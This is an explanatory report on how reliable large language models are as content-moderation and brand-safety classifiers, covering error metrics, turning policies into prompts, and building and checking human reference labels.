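# Language models as content-moderation classifiers: how reliable they are and how to validate them

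## What a moderation classifier decides and how its errors are counted

A moderation classifier is a program that labels a piece of content, such as a post, web page, video or advertisement, as safe or unsafe, sometimes with a category and a level of risk. Social media platforms use these labels to decide what to remove or show to fewer people, and advertisers use similar labels to decide where their ads may run. For years the classifier was usually a word list or a statistical model trained only for this task. Increasingly, it is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT) that takes a written policy as input and applies it to the content.

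Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the biggest test of the change so far. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes Meta's new moderation tools as built on large language models. Meta (2026) plans to roll them out over several years, wherever they consistently beat its current methods, and to leave people in charge of decisions like reports to the police. The Financial Times then reported that Meta aimed to have AI do more than 90% of review work for some kinds of content by the end of 2026, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). By late November, Meta employees had told the Guardian that the systems missed nuance, especially outside English, and often took down posts that broke no rule. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes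 than people while finding 10% more violations, according to Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). The two accounts may not conflict, depending on which errors one counts and out of what total.

### Moderation, brand safety and brand suitability

Content moderation means finding content that breaks the law or a platform's rules and acting on it. The platform may delete a post, rank it lower or suspend the account behind it. Brand safety concerns only whether an ad may appear beside the content. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining brand safety*, describes it as a floor that excludes material no mainstream advertiser wants to fund, such as terrorist propaganda or child exploitation. Above that floor, brand suitability is one advertiser's tolerance for lawful but sensitive content. A toy company may refuse a page that a video game publisher is happy to advertise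 on (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining brand suitability*), and neither decision is an error.

Content can be unsuitable for advertisers even when few people would call it harmful. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested language models for Zefr, a vendor (a company that sells content classification or ad verification), with children's videos as one of three risk categories. Alcohol and pharmaceutical brands want to avoid advertising to children, and sometimes the law requires them to, but no moderator would take the videos down. Brand-safety tools also flag news about violence, pandemics and extremism. Smith, Grossman and colleagues (2026) note in *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* that newsrooms cover these subjects all the time, although editors keep most toxic language out of professional news.

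The border between moderation and ad decisions isn't perfectly clean. The EU's Digital Services Act, in the text that Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions* reproduces, lists demonetisation next to removal and demotion in its definition of content moderation. And a publisher whose pages advertisers avoid has lost something real even if every word stays online. Smith and colleagues cite an industry estimate that overcautious keyword blocking cost US news publishers $2.8 billion, set against $12 billion of digital advertising revenue in 2019. (It is an industry estimate, so hold it loosely.)

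A classifier's accuracy can only be measured against a policy, meaning the written rules for which content counts as unsafe or unsuitable, because the correct label depends on the classifier's purpose. For example, "unsafe" can be the correct label for a battlefield report when an airline is deciding where to run its ads, but the wrong label under a platform's rules.

### One ad placement, step by step

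For example, an airline might accept feature journalism about death and injury but reject breaking coverage, and a news site might have just published an article about an earthquake.

Before any reader arrives, the vendor collects the article's text and metadata, such as the title, and runs them through its own models and hand-written rules. These assign a risk level in each of several categories, and the vendor stores the result. It has to do this in advance because ad auctions settle in milliseconds, too fast to classify the page during the auction, according to PPC Land, a digital advertising trade news site.

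When a reader opens the article, an exchange sends a bid request, a short message describing the empty ad slot, to demand-side platforms, the programs that buy ads for advertisers. The airline's platform looks up the page's address in its copy of the vendor's ratings. If the rating falls outside the airline's tolerance, the platform doesn't bid.

According to Google's *About Integral Ad Science's media quality verification*, when a page has no rating, Google's buying platform, Display & Video 360, sends the address to Integral Ad Science, a large vendor. The vendor usually returns a rating within 24 hours. Until then, an advertiser who has excluded even one category, such as alcohol, won't bid on the page. A day is a long time for a news story, so the earthquake article could lose much of its advertising before anyone has judged its content.

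Suppose the airline does bid, and wins. Many advertisers also wrap the ad in a vendor's tag, which is code that runs where the ad loads and checks the surrounding content again. Depending on its settings, the tag either blocks the ad before it displays or records what the ad appeared next to. DoubleVerify, another large vendor, gives the example of an earthquake that happens halfway through a campaign. Without a filter before the bid, the advertiser keeps buying slots next to coverage of the earthquake, and the tag keeps blocking the ads.

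The advertiser may still pay for those blocked slots. Mondelēz, the snack company, was losing an average of 11% of its impressions this way, according to AdExchanger. When it began running the check before bidding in 2019, the share fell to about 4%.

After delivery, the vendor reports a violation rate, the share of ads that ran beside content outside the advertiser's policy. The vendor calculates this rate from a classifier's labels. If the same model rates a page before the bid and again afterwards, it can wrongly pass the page both times, and the ad is not counted as a violation.

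Not every placement gets all of these checks. For example, Google's platform supports Integral Ad Science on YouTube only for measurement after the fact. Ratings can also apply either to an individual page, post or video (content-level) or to a whole site, channel or app (property-level). Under a property-level rating, the earthquake article inherits the news site's rating. The Media Rating Council, which audits advertising measurement, notes that the industry's older verification guidelines cover site-level keywords and text and set no requirements for classifying images, video or audio.

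### Four kinds of classifier

Keyword lists flag any page that contains a listed word. They are cheap but predictably flag harmless pages. Smith and colleagues give the example of an article on breast cancer research that a tool flags because of the word "breast".

Trained classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. Platforms have used them for moderation since around 2016, according to *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025). These classifiers can use context that a word list misses, but they learn the policy from the labelled examples, so a new policy requires new labels and retraining.

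Guard models are language models trained specifically to label content as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known one.

General-purpose models, such as those in the GPT and Gemini families, have no special training for moderation. The operator puts the policy and the content in the prompt and asks for a verdict. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that has worked this way every day for over a year. The model receives a post's images and text along with a policy description that specialists have reviewed, and it returns a label, a reason and a confidence level. Pinterest uses these labels to measure how much violating content people see, rather than to remove posts. The system is about 15 times faster than human review alone and costs less than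 a tenth as much, and Dobi and colleagues describe its decision quality as comparable.

The main advantage of putting the policy in the prompt is that it can be changed without retraining. Bernard reports a talk by Dave Willner, OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, who compared current policy-writing to "designing airplanes without a wind tunnel". A team changes a rule, then waits months for models or contractors to be retrained before it can see the effect. With the policy in the prompt, the team can test new wording the same day. Willner has a stake in this because he co-founded a company that sells such a model. That model, CoPE, blurs the categories a little because it was trained for moderation but still takes the policy as input. His point about speed still seems right, but it makes validation awkward. Editing the policy in effect creates a new classifier, which has to be tested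 again because the earlier results were measured on the old one.

In *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024) considered language models too slow and expensive to run on every ad. They grouped similar ads, had the model review one from each group and copied its verdict to the rest. This cut the number of reviews more than a thousandfold and still caught twice as many violating ads as an older kind of model. However, a wrong verdict spreads to every ad in the group.

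### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier checks 100,000 pages, of which 1,000 are unsafe under the policy. It catches 90% of the unsafe pages and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It therefore flags 900 unsafe pages and 4,950 safe ones, misses 100 unsafe pages, and correctly passes 94,050 safe ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe pages | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safe pages | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
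| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

All the usual measures come from these few numbers.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all items that are unsafe | 1,000 / 100,000 = 1% |
| Recall | share of unsafe items that the classifier flags | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
| Miss rate | share of unsafe items that it passes as safe (one minus recall) | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
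| False-alarm rate | share of safe items that it flags as unsafe | 4,950 / 99,000 = 5% |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are in fact unsafe | 900 / 5,850 = 15.4% |
| Accuracy | share of all items that it labels correctly | 94,950 / 100,000 = 94.95% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 26.3% |

More than five out of six flags are wrong. There are 99 safe pages for every unsafe one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the safe pages produces more false flags than correct ones. F1, which combines precision and recall into one score and stays close to the lower of the two, is only 26.3%.

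Accuracy is worse than useless here. A program that calls every page safe would score 99%, beating the classifier's 94.95%, and would catch nothing. Another flattering number is the share of passed pages that really are safe, which is 99.9%. An advertiser who heard only that figure would feel well protected, although a tenth of the unsafe pages got through. (The program that calls everything safe scores 99% on this one as well.)

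Precision depends on prevalence as much as on the classifier. Writing *r* for recall, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *p* for prevalence,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The classifier in the example would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9% for half of its flags to be right. When violations are rarer, the rate must be lower still. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of content violates a policy, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. They therefore tune their prompts to reduce false alarms first, as long as recall stays acceptable. Precision rises when violations are more common. In Levi and colleagues' test set, 823 of 1,500 videos are risky. On a set with that mix, the example's classifier would have a precision of about 96% instead of 15.4%, with the same error rates. A precision figure therefore means little without the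 prevalence in the data used to measure it.

The prevalence of violating content is low on large platforms. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07 to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content at 0.20 to 0.21%. These are shares of views, as Meta's *Prevalence* explains, so a post counts once for each view it gets. They also describe what remains after moderation, which differs from the mix of content that a classifier first receives. Google's *Transparency Report* uses a similar measure for YouTube, the estimated percentage of video views that go to violating videos.

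The same errors can look common or rare depending on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the precision of its removals as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was an error. Those errors amount to less than one in 1,000 of all the content people posted. Both figures are correct, but Meta's users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content that quarter, so a rate below one in 1,000 could still mean hundreds of millions of wrongful removals. Neither figure measures the miss rate.

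Meta's reply to the Guardian has a similar gap. The figure of "13 percent fewer mistakes" compares the systems with human reviewers, and nobody can convert it into a false-alarm rate without knowing how often the reviewers erred. It is also an average, so Meta and its unhappy employees could both be right if the systems beat people overall but do much worse in some languages.

### What "reliable" means

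In the rest of this report, a classifier is reliable if its decisions match the policy and are consistent, its confidence matches how often it is right, and it performs similarly across kinds of content.

When accuracy is measured against the written policy, flagging a post that the policy permits is an error, even if the post is borderline. Dobi and colleagues count errors this way, and find that most of their model's false alarms are borderline posts and few are harmless. People also have to set the reference labels, the answers treated as correct, and these can shift. When Meta's measured prevalence of nudity and graphic violence rose in late 2025, the company attributed most of the rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

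A classifier is consistent if it gives the same page the same verdict each time, even after someone rewords the instructions without changing their meaning. It is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, which lets the operator tell which cases need human review.

Evenness is the easiest to overlook, since a good average can hide a high error rate on some kinds of content. Bernard describes work by Kristina Gligoric, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, on posts that quote a hateful view to argue against it. Language models mistook such posts for hate speech in at least 15 to 20% of cases, though asking the models to reason step by step reduced the rate substantially. If such posts make up 1% of a platform's safe content, a classifier that wrongly flags a fifth of them adds only 0.2 percentage points to its overall false-alarm rate.

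## Turning a policy into questions a model can answer

Platforms write moderation policies for people, and the policies are long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky, more than 10,000 in TikTok's and more than 26,000 in Meta's. An advertiser's instruction can be as short as "avoid alcohol content". Somebody has to turn either kind of text into a prompt that asks a model a clear question about one item at a time. Most of that work is deciding cases that the original wording left open.

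### What goes into the prompt

The prompt has to specify which content the model judges. For a news article, that might be the headline, text and images, but not the readers' comments or linked pages. This choice can change the verdict, since a reply that looks rude on its own may be a joke between friends when read in its thread. Majumdar and colleagues had models judge each post alone and list this as a limitation. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) have models read whole chatbot conversations, because a user can build up to a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

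Each category then needs a definition. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, recommend defining the basic terms first and using them to define the categories. They warn that a model may overlook gender or extend protection to hobbyists if a hate speech policy doesn't list the groups it protects. They also put a category's exceptions before its rule, because most content falls outside any given category. They base this advice on their experience with the models of early 2024 and give no measurements, so a team should test it before relying on it.

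Exceptions, typically for news, education, fiction and quotation, need to be written as carefully as the rule. For example, "except news" doesn't settle whether the exception covers an opinion column or a stranger's video of a bombing with a headline pasted on top.

The last choice is between a yes/no verdict and a graded one. Grades let each advertiser set its own tolerance using the same ratings, but they only work if each level is defined clearly enough that two readers would apply it the same way. Berlin and Swanda used words such as "HIGH" and "MODERATE" to tell their models how cautious to be, and found that two models given the same word still decided the same borderline case differently. Labels such as "high risk" and "medium risk" probably have the same weakness when used without definitions.

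### The industry's shared categories

Advertising did have a shared set of grades. The World Federation of Advertisers founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019, and GARM's *Brand Safety Floor + Suitability Framework* sorts sensitive content into 12 categories, from adult content to misinformation. Each category has its own brand-safety floor and three tiers of risk above it. Two of the categories look like this, in shortened form:

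| Level | Death, injury or military conflict | Drugs, tobacco and alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Graphic depictions of deliberate harm; live footage of military action | Promoting illegal drug use; promoting alcohol or tobacco to minors |
| High risk | Depictions of death or injury; insensitive treatment of a conflict | Glamorising illegal drugs; irresponsible content that encourages minors to drink or smoke |
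| Medium risk | Drama and entertainment; breaking news and opinion | Drama and entertainment; breaking news and opinion |
| Low risk | Educational or scientific treatment; news features | Educational or scientific treatment; news features |

The risk tiers depend mostly on how a page treats its subject. For example, a breaking news report on a battle is medium risk, while a feature on the same battle is low risk.

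This table needs editing before it goes into a prompt. It doesn't define words like "insensitive" and "gratuitous," and its high-risk entry for spam and malware describes online piracy, apparently because someone copied it from the piracy row. A person would notice the mistake and work around it, but a model might apply the entry literally.

GARM no longer exists. X, Elon Musk's social media company, filed an antitrust suit against it in August 2024, and within days GARM announced that it would stop its activities because it couldn't afford to fight the case, as Webster (2024) reported in *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*. In April 2026 the FTC, the US competition and consumer protection agency, accused the advertising agencies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of colluding through GARM and an American trade body to impose common brand-safety standards. Havas settled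 similar allegations in June, and all six of the largest agencies are now, according to the FTC, under orders that bar them from agreements that would set common standards. An advertiser can still decide its own tolerance, and the FTC's complaint faulted the agencies for depriving advertisers of standards tailored to them.

GARM's categories are still in use, although the organisation no longer exists. The European publisher DPG Media offers 12 categories at low and medium risk in its *Brand Suitability Controls*, which leaves out the high-risk tier and cites GARM's framework as the source of that tier. The advertising industry's standard list of page topics also has a branch for sensitive subjects with subcategories from the framework, according to the language-technology company Geneea. In Google's buying tool, an advertiser can block DoubleVerify's high-risk tier, its high and medium tiers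 together, or any of more than 20 separate categories, according to Google's *Brand safety targeting*. Google's own settings are called Maximum, Moderate and Limited inventory, and Rijo notes that two of those names changed in 2026.

So two products can both offer a "medium risk" tier but define it differently. Anyone validating a classifier needs the tier's written definition to decide whether a label is right.

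### Why a toxicity score won't do

A toxicity classifier estimates how likely a text is to be rude, abusive or hateful. A high score does not necessarily mean the text is unsuitable for ads, though such scores are easy to get and tempting to use that way.

But a sober report of an air strike contains no insults or slurs. Suppose the report and a cake recipe both score 0.02 out of 1 for toxicity. An advertiser that avoids war coverage wants to block the report but not the recipe. No toxicity threshold can do that, because any threshold low enough to block the report would block the recipe too. GARM's grid rates the report medium risk for its subject and format, regardless of its tone.

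A toxicity score may also be high for content an advertiser would accept. For example, a video game publisher may be happy to advertise beside a stand-up routine full of swearing. The score can help with one category, such as hate speech or profanity, but it can't replace the advertiser's whole policy.

### "Avoid alcohol content", rewritten

Suppose a car maker tells its agency to avoid alcohol content. The company wants to avoid pages that promote drinking and reports of drink-driving, but it doesn't object to stories about recovery from addiction.

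The simplest prompt is one broad question, "Is this alcohol content?" Alcohol is central to a wine review, a report of a fatal drink-driving crash, and a woman's account of getting sober after she crashed her own car while drunk. On a plain reading, the answer is yes for all three, so the car maker avoids them all. But a model might instead pass the recovery story as health content, and the question doesn't rule that out either.

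The narrow version defines the unit as the article's headline, text and images, and asks five questions:

1. Does the article encourage or approve of drinking by people under the legal age?
2. Is alcohol a main subject, as opposed to a passing mention?
3. Does the article recommend, rate or sell an alcoholic drink, or make drinking look glamorous?
4. Does it describe a crash, crime, injury or death in which someone involved had been drinking?
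5. Is it mainly about recovery from addiction, or about drinking less?

A rule outside the model combines the answers. The car maker avoids the page if the answer to question 1 is yes, or if 2 and 3 are both yes, or if 4 is yes and 5 is no.

| | Wine review | Drink-driving report | Recovery story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad question | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid |
| 1. Encourages underage drinking | No | No | No |
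| 2. Main subject | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Promotes drink or drinking | Yes | No | No |
| 4. Crash, crime or injury | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Recovery or drinking less | No | No | Yes |
| Verdict for the car maker | Avoid | Avoid | Allow |

Question 2 doesn't change the result for these three articles. It covers cases like a restaurant review that praises the wine list in one sentence. Without question 5, the crash would have ruled out the recovery story.

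GARM's tiers would have worked badly for this advertiser. The drink-driving report is breaking news, so it is medium risk, and the recovery story is probably a feature, so it is low risk. The wine review fits no tier neatly, but the nearest match is "informative treatment", which is also low risk. An advertiser that blocked high and medium risk would therefore still appear beside the wine review, the only one of the three pages meant to sell wine.

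Narrow yes/no questions, which Zefr also uses, make errors easier to find because a wrong verdict traces back to a particular answer or to the rule. Advertisers can also apply their own rules to the stored answers without running the model again. A winery, for example, would welcome the wine review but would be unlikely to want its ad beside the other two articles, so its rule is to avoid the page if the answer to question 1, 4 or 5 is yes.

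Splitting a policy into several questions gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If each of five answers is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right on only 77% of pages. Some wrong answers don't change the verdict (an error on question 2 doesn't affect the verdict on the drink-driving report), but the team has to test the combined verdict as well as the separate answers.

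### Written rules or labelled examples

Another way to convey a policy is to show the model past decisions and let it generalise. Majumdar and colleagues compared this with written instructions on 4,000 Bluesky posts. They drew 1,000 posts at random, 1,000 that Bluesky had labelled harmful, 1,000 unlabelled ones that closely resembled those, and 1,000 from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. Two of the researchers labelled every post, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers judged 2.7% of the random posts unsafe.

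For the written version, the team split Bluesky's policy into short label descriptions, the principles behind them, and detailed rules with exceptions. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' rules, so the team took the detailed rules from Hive, the company whose classifier applies some of Bluesky's labels automatically. Models given only the label descriptions flagged far too many posts. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. It slowed the models only a little. Gemma 4, an open model, went from about 61 posts a minute to 49.

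For the example-based version, the prompt contained ten past decisions for each label and ten safe posts. The most typical examples of each label worked best. Choosing the examples most similar to the post under review made models flag too many posts, particularly as "rude".

These are the results on the random posts:

| | Full written policy: precision / recall / F1 | Typical examples: precision / recall / F1 |
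|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% / 67% / 60% | 53% / 67% / 59% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% / 67% / 52% | 31% / 92% / 47% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% / 58% / 41% | 27% / 88% / 42% |

Bluesky's own system scored 100% precision, 12% recall and an F1 of 22% on the same posts. The models clearly find many more of the unsafe posts, but finer comparisons are less reliable because they depend on few posts. Only 2.7% of the random sample is unsafe, or about 27 posts, so a recall of 67% means finding 18 of them. Gemini's lead over Gemma with the written policy amounts to about ten fewer false flags.

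With examples, Gemma and GPT-5.6 caught more unsafe posts but also raised more false alarms. One possible reason is that the examples were Bluesky's own decisions, and the researchers judged about one in six of the labelled posts in their benchmark to be safe. Examples pass on any mistakes in the earlier decisions. They also make queries slower and more expensive, because each query carries dozens of extra posts with their images. Gemma ran about 6.5 times slower than with the full policy, and GPT-5.6's bill was 32 times higher. A written policy with detailed rules therefore looks like the better default.

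Even the full policy left room for disagreement. Majumdar and colleagues took the posts from the already-labelled set that two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, had labelled differently, and two of the researchers independently judged which model had decided better. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.27 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers had reached 0.81 when labelling the benchmark itself. In one case, Gemma labelled a post insulting Christ in crude sexual terms as intolerance and Qwen labelled it as rude, and the two judges couldn't agree on whether both answers were acceptable. A stronger model wouldn't fix a case like that, because the policy doesn't settle it.

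### Definitions that settle the hard cases

Berlin and Swanda write the missing answers down in a document they call a constitution, which replaces a paragraph-long definition and, for harassment, runs to more than 300 lines. It sets out three elements: a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. The model flags a conversation only if all three are present. Each element is in effect a narrow yes/no question with its own definitions, exclusions, worked examples and past rulings.

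One way to find gaps in a policy is to have models from different companies label the same conversations. When the models disagree, an AI tool traces the disagreement to a passage in the policy and drafts a ruling, which a person accepts, changes or rejects.

They tested the result on real ChatGPT conversations, with six models and three categories: harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. With the paragraph definition, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations. With the constitution, they disagreed in 0.4, a 57-fold drop and the largest in the study. Agreement improved much less for hate speech, which a short definition already captures fairly well. For harmful content in that category, disagreement between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus fell from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000 conversations.

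Part of the drop may come from narrowing the category. The constitution excludes a lot that the paragraph left open, such as abuse aimed at fictional characters or at the AI itself. The narrower a category gets, the more often two models agree simply because neither applies the label. Agreement also doesn't make the label right. On a separate set of harmful chatbot requests, the first harassment constitution missed 65% of what human annotators called harassment. Many of the misses were requests to invent defamatory stories about politicians, which the constitution excluded by design. A later version still missed 48%.

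People followed the long document less consistently than the models did. On 392 of those requests, three annotators using the full constitution for non-violent crime were not unanimous 30.1% of the time, compared with 8.4% for three models. For example, the document lists piracy as a crime, but most annotators didn't flag requests to download films for free. Model size also matters. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus, the small GPT-5.4 Nano flagged too much, often matching a harmful keyword and missing the exclusion that followed. A team that validates its policy on a large model and then switches to a cheaper one can't assume the new model will apply the exceptions correctly.

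### Does the model use the criterion it is given?

All of these methods assume that a model answers the question in the prompt. If it instead judges whether the content is harmful in general, splitting a policy into five questions may produce the same answer five times.

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*. They wrote three one-paragraph criteria. A text is unsafe under the first if harmful language is explicit or dominant (appearance), under the second if its author endorses or encourages harm (intention), and under the third if it gives usable instructions (demonstration). Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified texts from four public datasets under each criterion separately.

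Texts are informative when two criteria call for different answers. "How do I kill a person and get away with it?" is unsafe under the intention criterion but safe under demonstration, because it contains no instructions. Llama 3.1 called it unsafe under both criteria. On real chatbot conversations where intention and demonstration conflicted, the models got both labels right only 6 to 17% of the time, while random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. Their best result for this pair on any dataset was 53%. They were considerably better at distinguishing appearance from the other two criteria, with up to 86% on one dataset, so the prompt does have some effect on their answers.

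The problem was hard to see from accuracy alone. On a set of online comments, Gemini was 92% accurate on intention but caught only a quarter of the texts that were unsafe by that criterion.

The reference labels are imperfect. GPT-4.1 scored each text on features such as offensive wording and step-by-step detail, and fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. Five people checked 200 texts, and their majority verdict matched the labels 82% of the time for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration. Label errors could explain some of the failures, but probably not most. The models tested are also older than today's best, and Zhang and colleagues did not try longer definitions, which might well help.

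Guard models can be even harder to adapt to a new policy. In the Bluesky study, Llama Guard 4 reached an F1 of 14% on random posts with its own categories and 24% with Bluesky's policy in the prompt, while the general-purpose Llama 4 reached 44%. Shieldstral, a guard model designed to take new policies, flagged 34% of the random posts. But Berlin and Swanda found that gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open model built for the same purpose, usually agreed with Opus about as closely as much larger models did.

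A team can run the same kind of test on its own policy by collecting items for which two of its questions have opposite answers. The drink-driving report is one, because it describes a crash (question 4) but doesn't promote drinking (question 3). A model that answers yes to both is probably reacting to the presence of alcohol, though the car maker's verdict on that page would still be correct.

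## Making reference labels to test against

Reference labels come from people who read each item and apply the policy, and these reviewers sometimes make mistakes. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to be wrong on 5% of items, and a less accurate one can score higher if it makes the same mistakes as the reviewers.

### The labelling procedure

Reviewers should work from the same written policy that goes into the model's prompt. If they also apply unwritten rules from a training session, the model's answers will be marked wrong for breaking rules that weren't in its prompt. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, the communication scholar Krippendorff requires that reviewers get identical written instructions and nothing else, that they don't discuss the work with each other, and that another team could repeat any training they had. A practice batch is a good way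 to meet the training condition, as long as the team adds every clarification from it to the written policy and uses new items for the real set.

At least two reviewers then label each item separately, without seeing the model's label. Krippendorff warns that two may not be enough, and a third can also break ties. In their test of moderation criteria, Zhang and colleagues used five people, hid the models' predictions from them and let them answer "uncertain". That option is worth copying because a reviewer who can't decide would otherwise have to guess, and the guess would look the same as a confident label.

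The team measures agreement on the independent labels before reviewers discuss them, because discussion raises agreement. Then a third reviewer, or whoever owns the policy, settles each dispute and writes down the reason. The original votes should stay in the file next to the final label. A page that all three reviewers flagged and a page that only two flagged are both labeled "unsafe", so without the votes nobody can tell later whether the model fails on clear cases or contested ones.

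### Measuring agreement

Suppose two reviewers label the same 1,000 pages. Each flags 50 pages, and they agree on 30 of them.

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| A passes | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They gave the same label to 960 pages, so their raw agreement is 96%. That sounds excellent, but when one of them flagged a page, the other flagged it only 60% of the time. Most of the agreement comes from pages that neither had any reason to flag. Two people who each flagged 50 pages at random would also agree on most pages:

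chance agreement = 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5%.

Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance, from chance to perfect agreement, that the reviewers actually covered:

kappa = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.58.

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. The reviewers disagreed on 4% of pages. Their pooled labels contain 100 flags out of 2,000, and two labels drawn at random from that pool would differ about 9.5% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.04/0.095, which is also 0.58.

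By convention, an alpha of at least 0.8 is good enough to rely on, and one between 0.667 and 0.8 supports only tentative conclusions. These two reviewers' alpha is below 0.667, despite their 96% agreement. A team whose mistakes would have serious consequences should set a higher threshold.

Kappa and alpha treat a consistently stricter reviewer differently. Suppose A flags only 30 pages and B flags 70, including all of A's. They still disagree on 40 pages, but kappa rises slightly, from 0.579 to 0.582, while alpha stays at 0.579. The difference hardly matters with numbers like these, but Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object to kappa partly because a systematic difference between reviewers shouldn't raise their score. Krippendorff has an interest in the comparison because he invented alpha, but the arithmetic is right.

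Alpha's practical advantages matter more. It works with any number of reviewers, even when some skipped items, and it can account for the order of graded labels. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five people rated newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Alpha was 0.76 when a one-step difference counted as a small disagreement and 0.48 when every difference counted the same. A team that labels pages as low, medium or high risk should use the ordered version and report that it did.

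Both measures also depend on the mix of items. If the two reviewers had each flagged 500 pages and still disagreed on 40, their raw agreement would again be 96%, but kappa would be 0.92. A team that adds many unsafe pages to its test set can therefore report a much higher kappa for reviewers who disagree just as often.

### Why reviewers disagree

The 40 disputed pages may need quite different treatments. After recording its agreement figure, the team can sort them by asking both reviewers which policy sentence they relied on for each page.

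The car maker avoids pages that promote alcohol or report drink-driving but allows stories about recovery. Suppose one reviewer passes a crash report because he missed the last paragraph, where the police say the driver had been drinking. The mistake was careless, so he corrects the label and the policy stays the same. If he does this often, he needs more training or a different job. The team can check by putting a few clear-cut pages back in his queue a month later, without telling him, and seeing whether he labels them the same way.

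Another disputed page is a recipe for beef in red wine that suggests a particular bottle to cook with. Both reviewers read it carefully, but the policy doesn't say whether suggesting a wine for cooking counts as recommending a drink. The policy's owner has to decide, add the ruling to the text and have the reviewers relabel every page it affects. The same wording has to go into the model's prompt, or the test will partly measure whether the model's labels happen to match a rule it wasn't given.

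One essay spends half its length on a crash and half on the author's sobriety. The policy question is whether the page is "mainly about recovery", and yes and no are both reasonable answers. More training won't resolve this. Another rule might settle this essay, but people would probably then disagree about a slightly different one. The team should mark the page as borderline and ask the car maker how to treat such pages.

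Berlin and Swanda looked at the 91 cases in which most of their human reviewers disagreed with most of their models about whether a chatbot user intended harm. The reviewers made two recurring mistakes. They assigned a conversation to a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, and then didn't apply the category they were judging. They also flagged alarming language, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the policy's tests. Asking about one category at a time should help with the first mistake. The second may come from having to keep 300 lines of rules in mind.

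Even experts disagree when a question is unclear. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three communication experts rated 200 supportive conversations. They agreed well on whether a reply gave practical advice (median kappa 0.77) but poorly on whether it conveyed an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29). Moderation policies that ask reviewers to judge a poster's intention probably have the same problem, because reviewers have to infer the intention from the post.

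### Do larger models handle disputed questions better?

A model's average score can hide that it does well on questions people find easy and badly on questions they argue about. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) tested for this on 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all about a German state election. Reviewers answered five questions about each post, and the study sorted the questions by alpha, a measure of how much the reviewers agreed. They mostly agreed on whether a post was political (0.81) and whether it concerned the state of Saxony (0.74). They agreed less on whether it was intolerant (0.48) and on two questions about what kind of entertainment it offered (0.55 and 0.38).

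On the first two questions, the researchers scored models against the majority vote. The largest Qwen 2.5 model did best in its family, and the two larger Gemma 3 models scored nearly the same. On the other three, they ran each model five times and compared the share of "yes" answers with the share of people who said yes, using the Brier score (the average squared gap between the two, so lower is better). On intolerance, the medium-sized model beat the largest in both families, scoring 0.17 against 0.31 for Gemma and 0.12 against 0.20 for Qwen.

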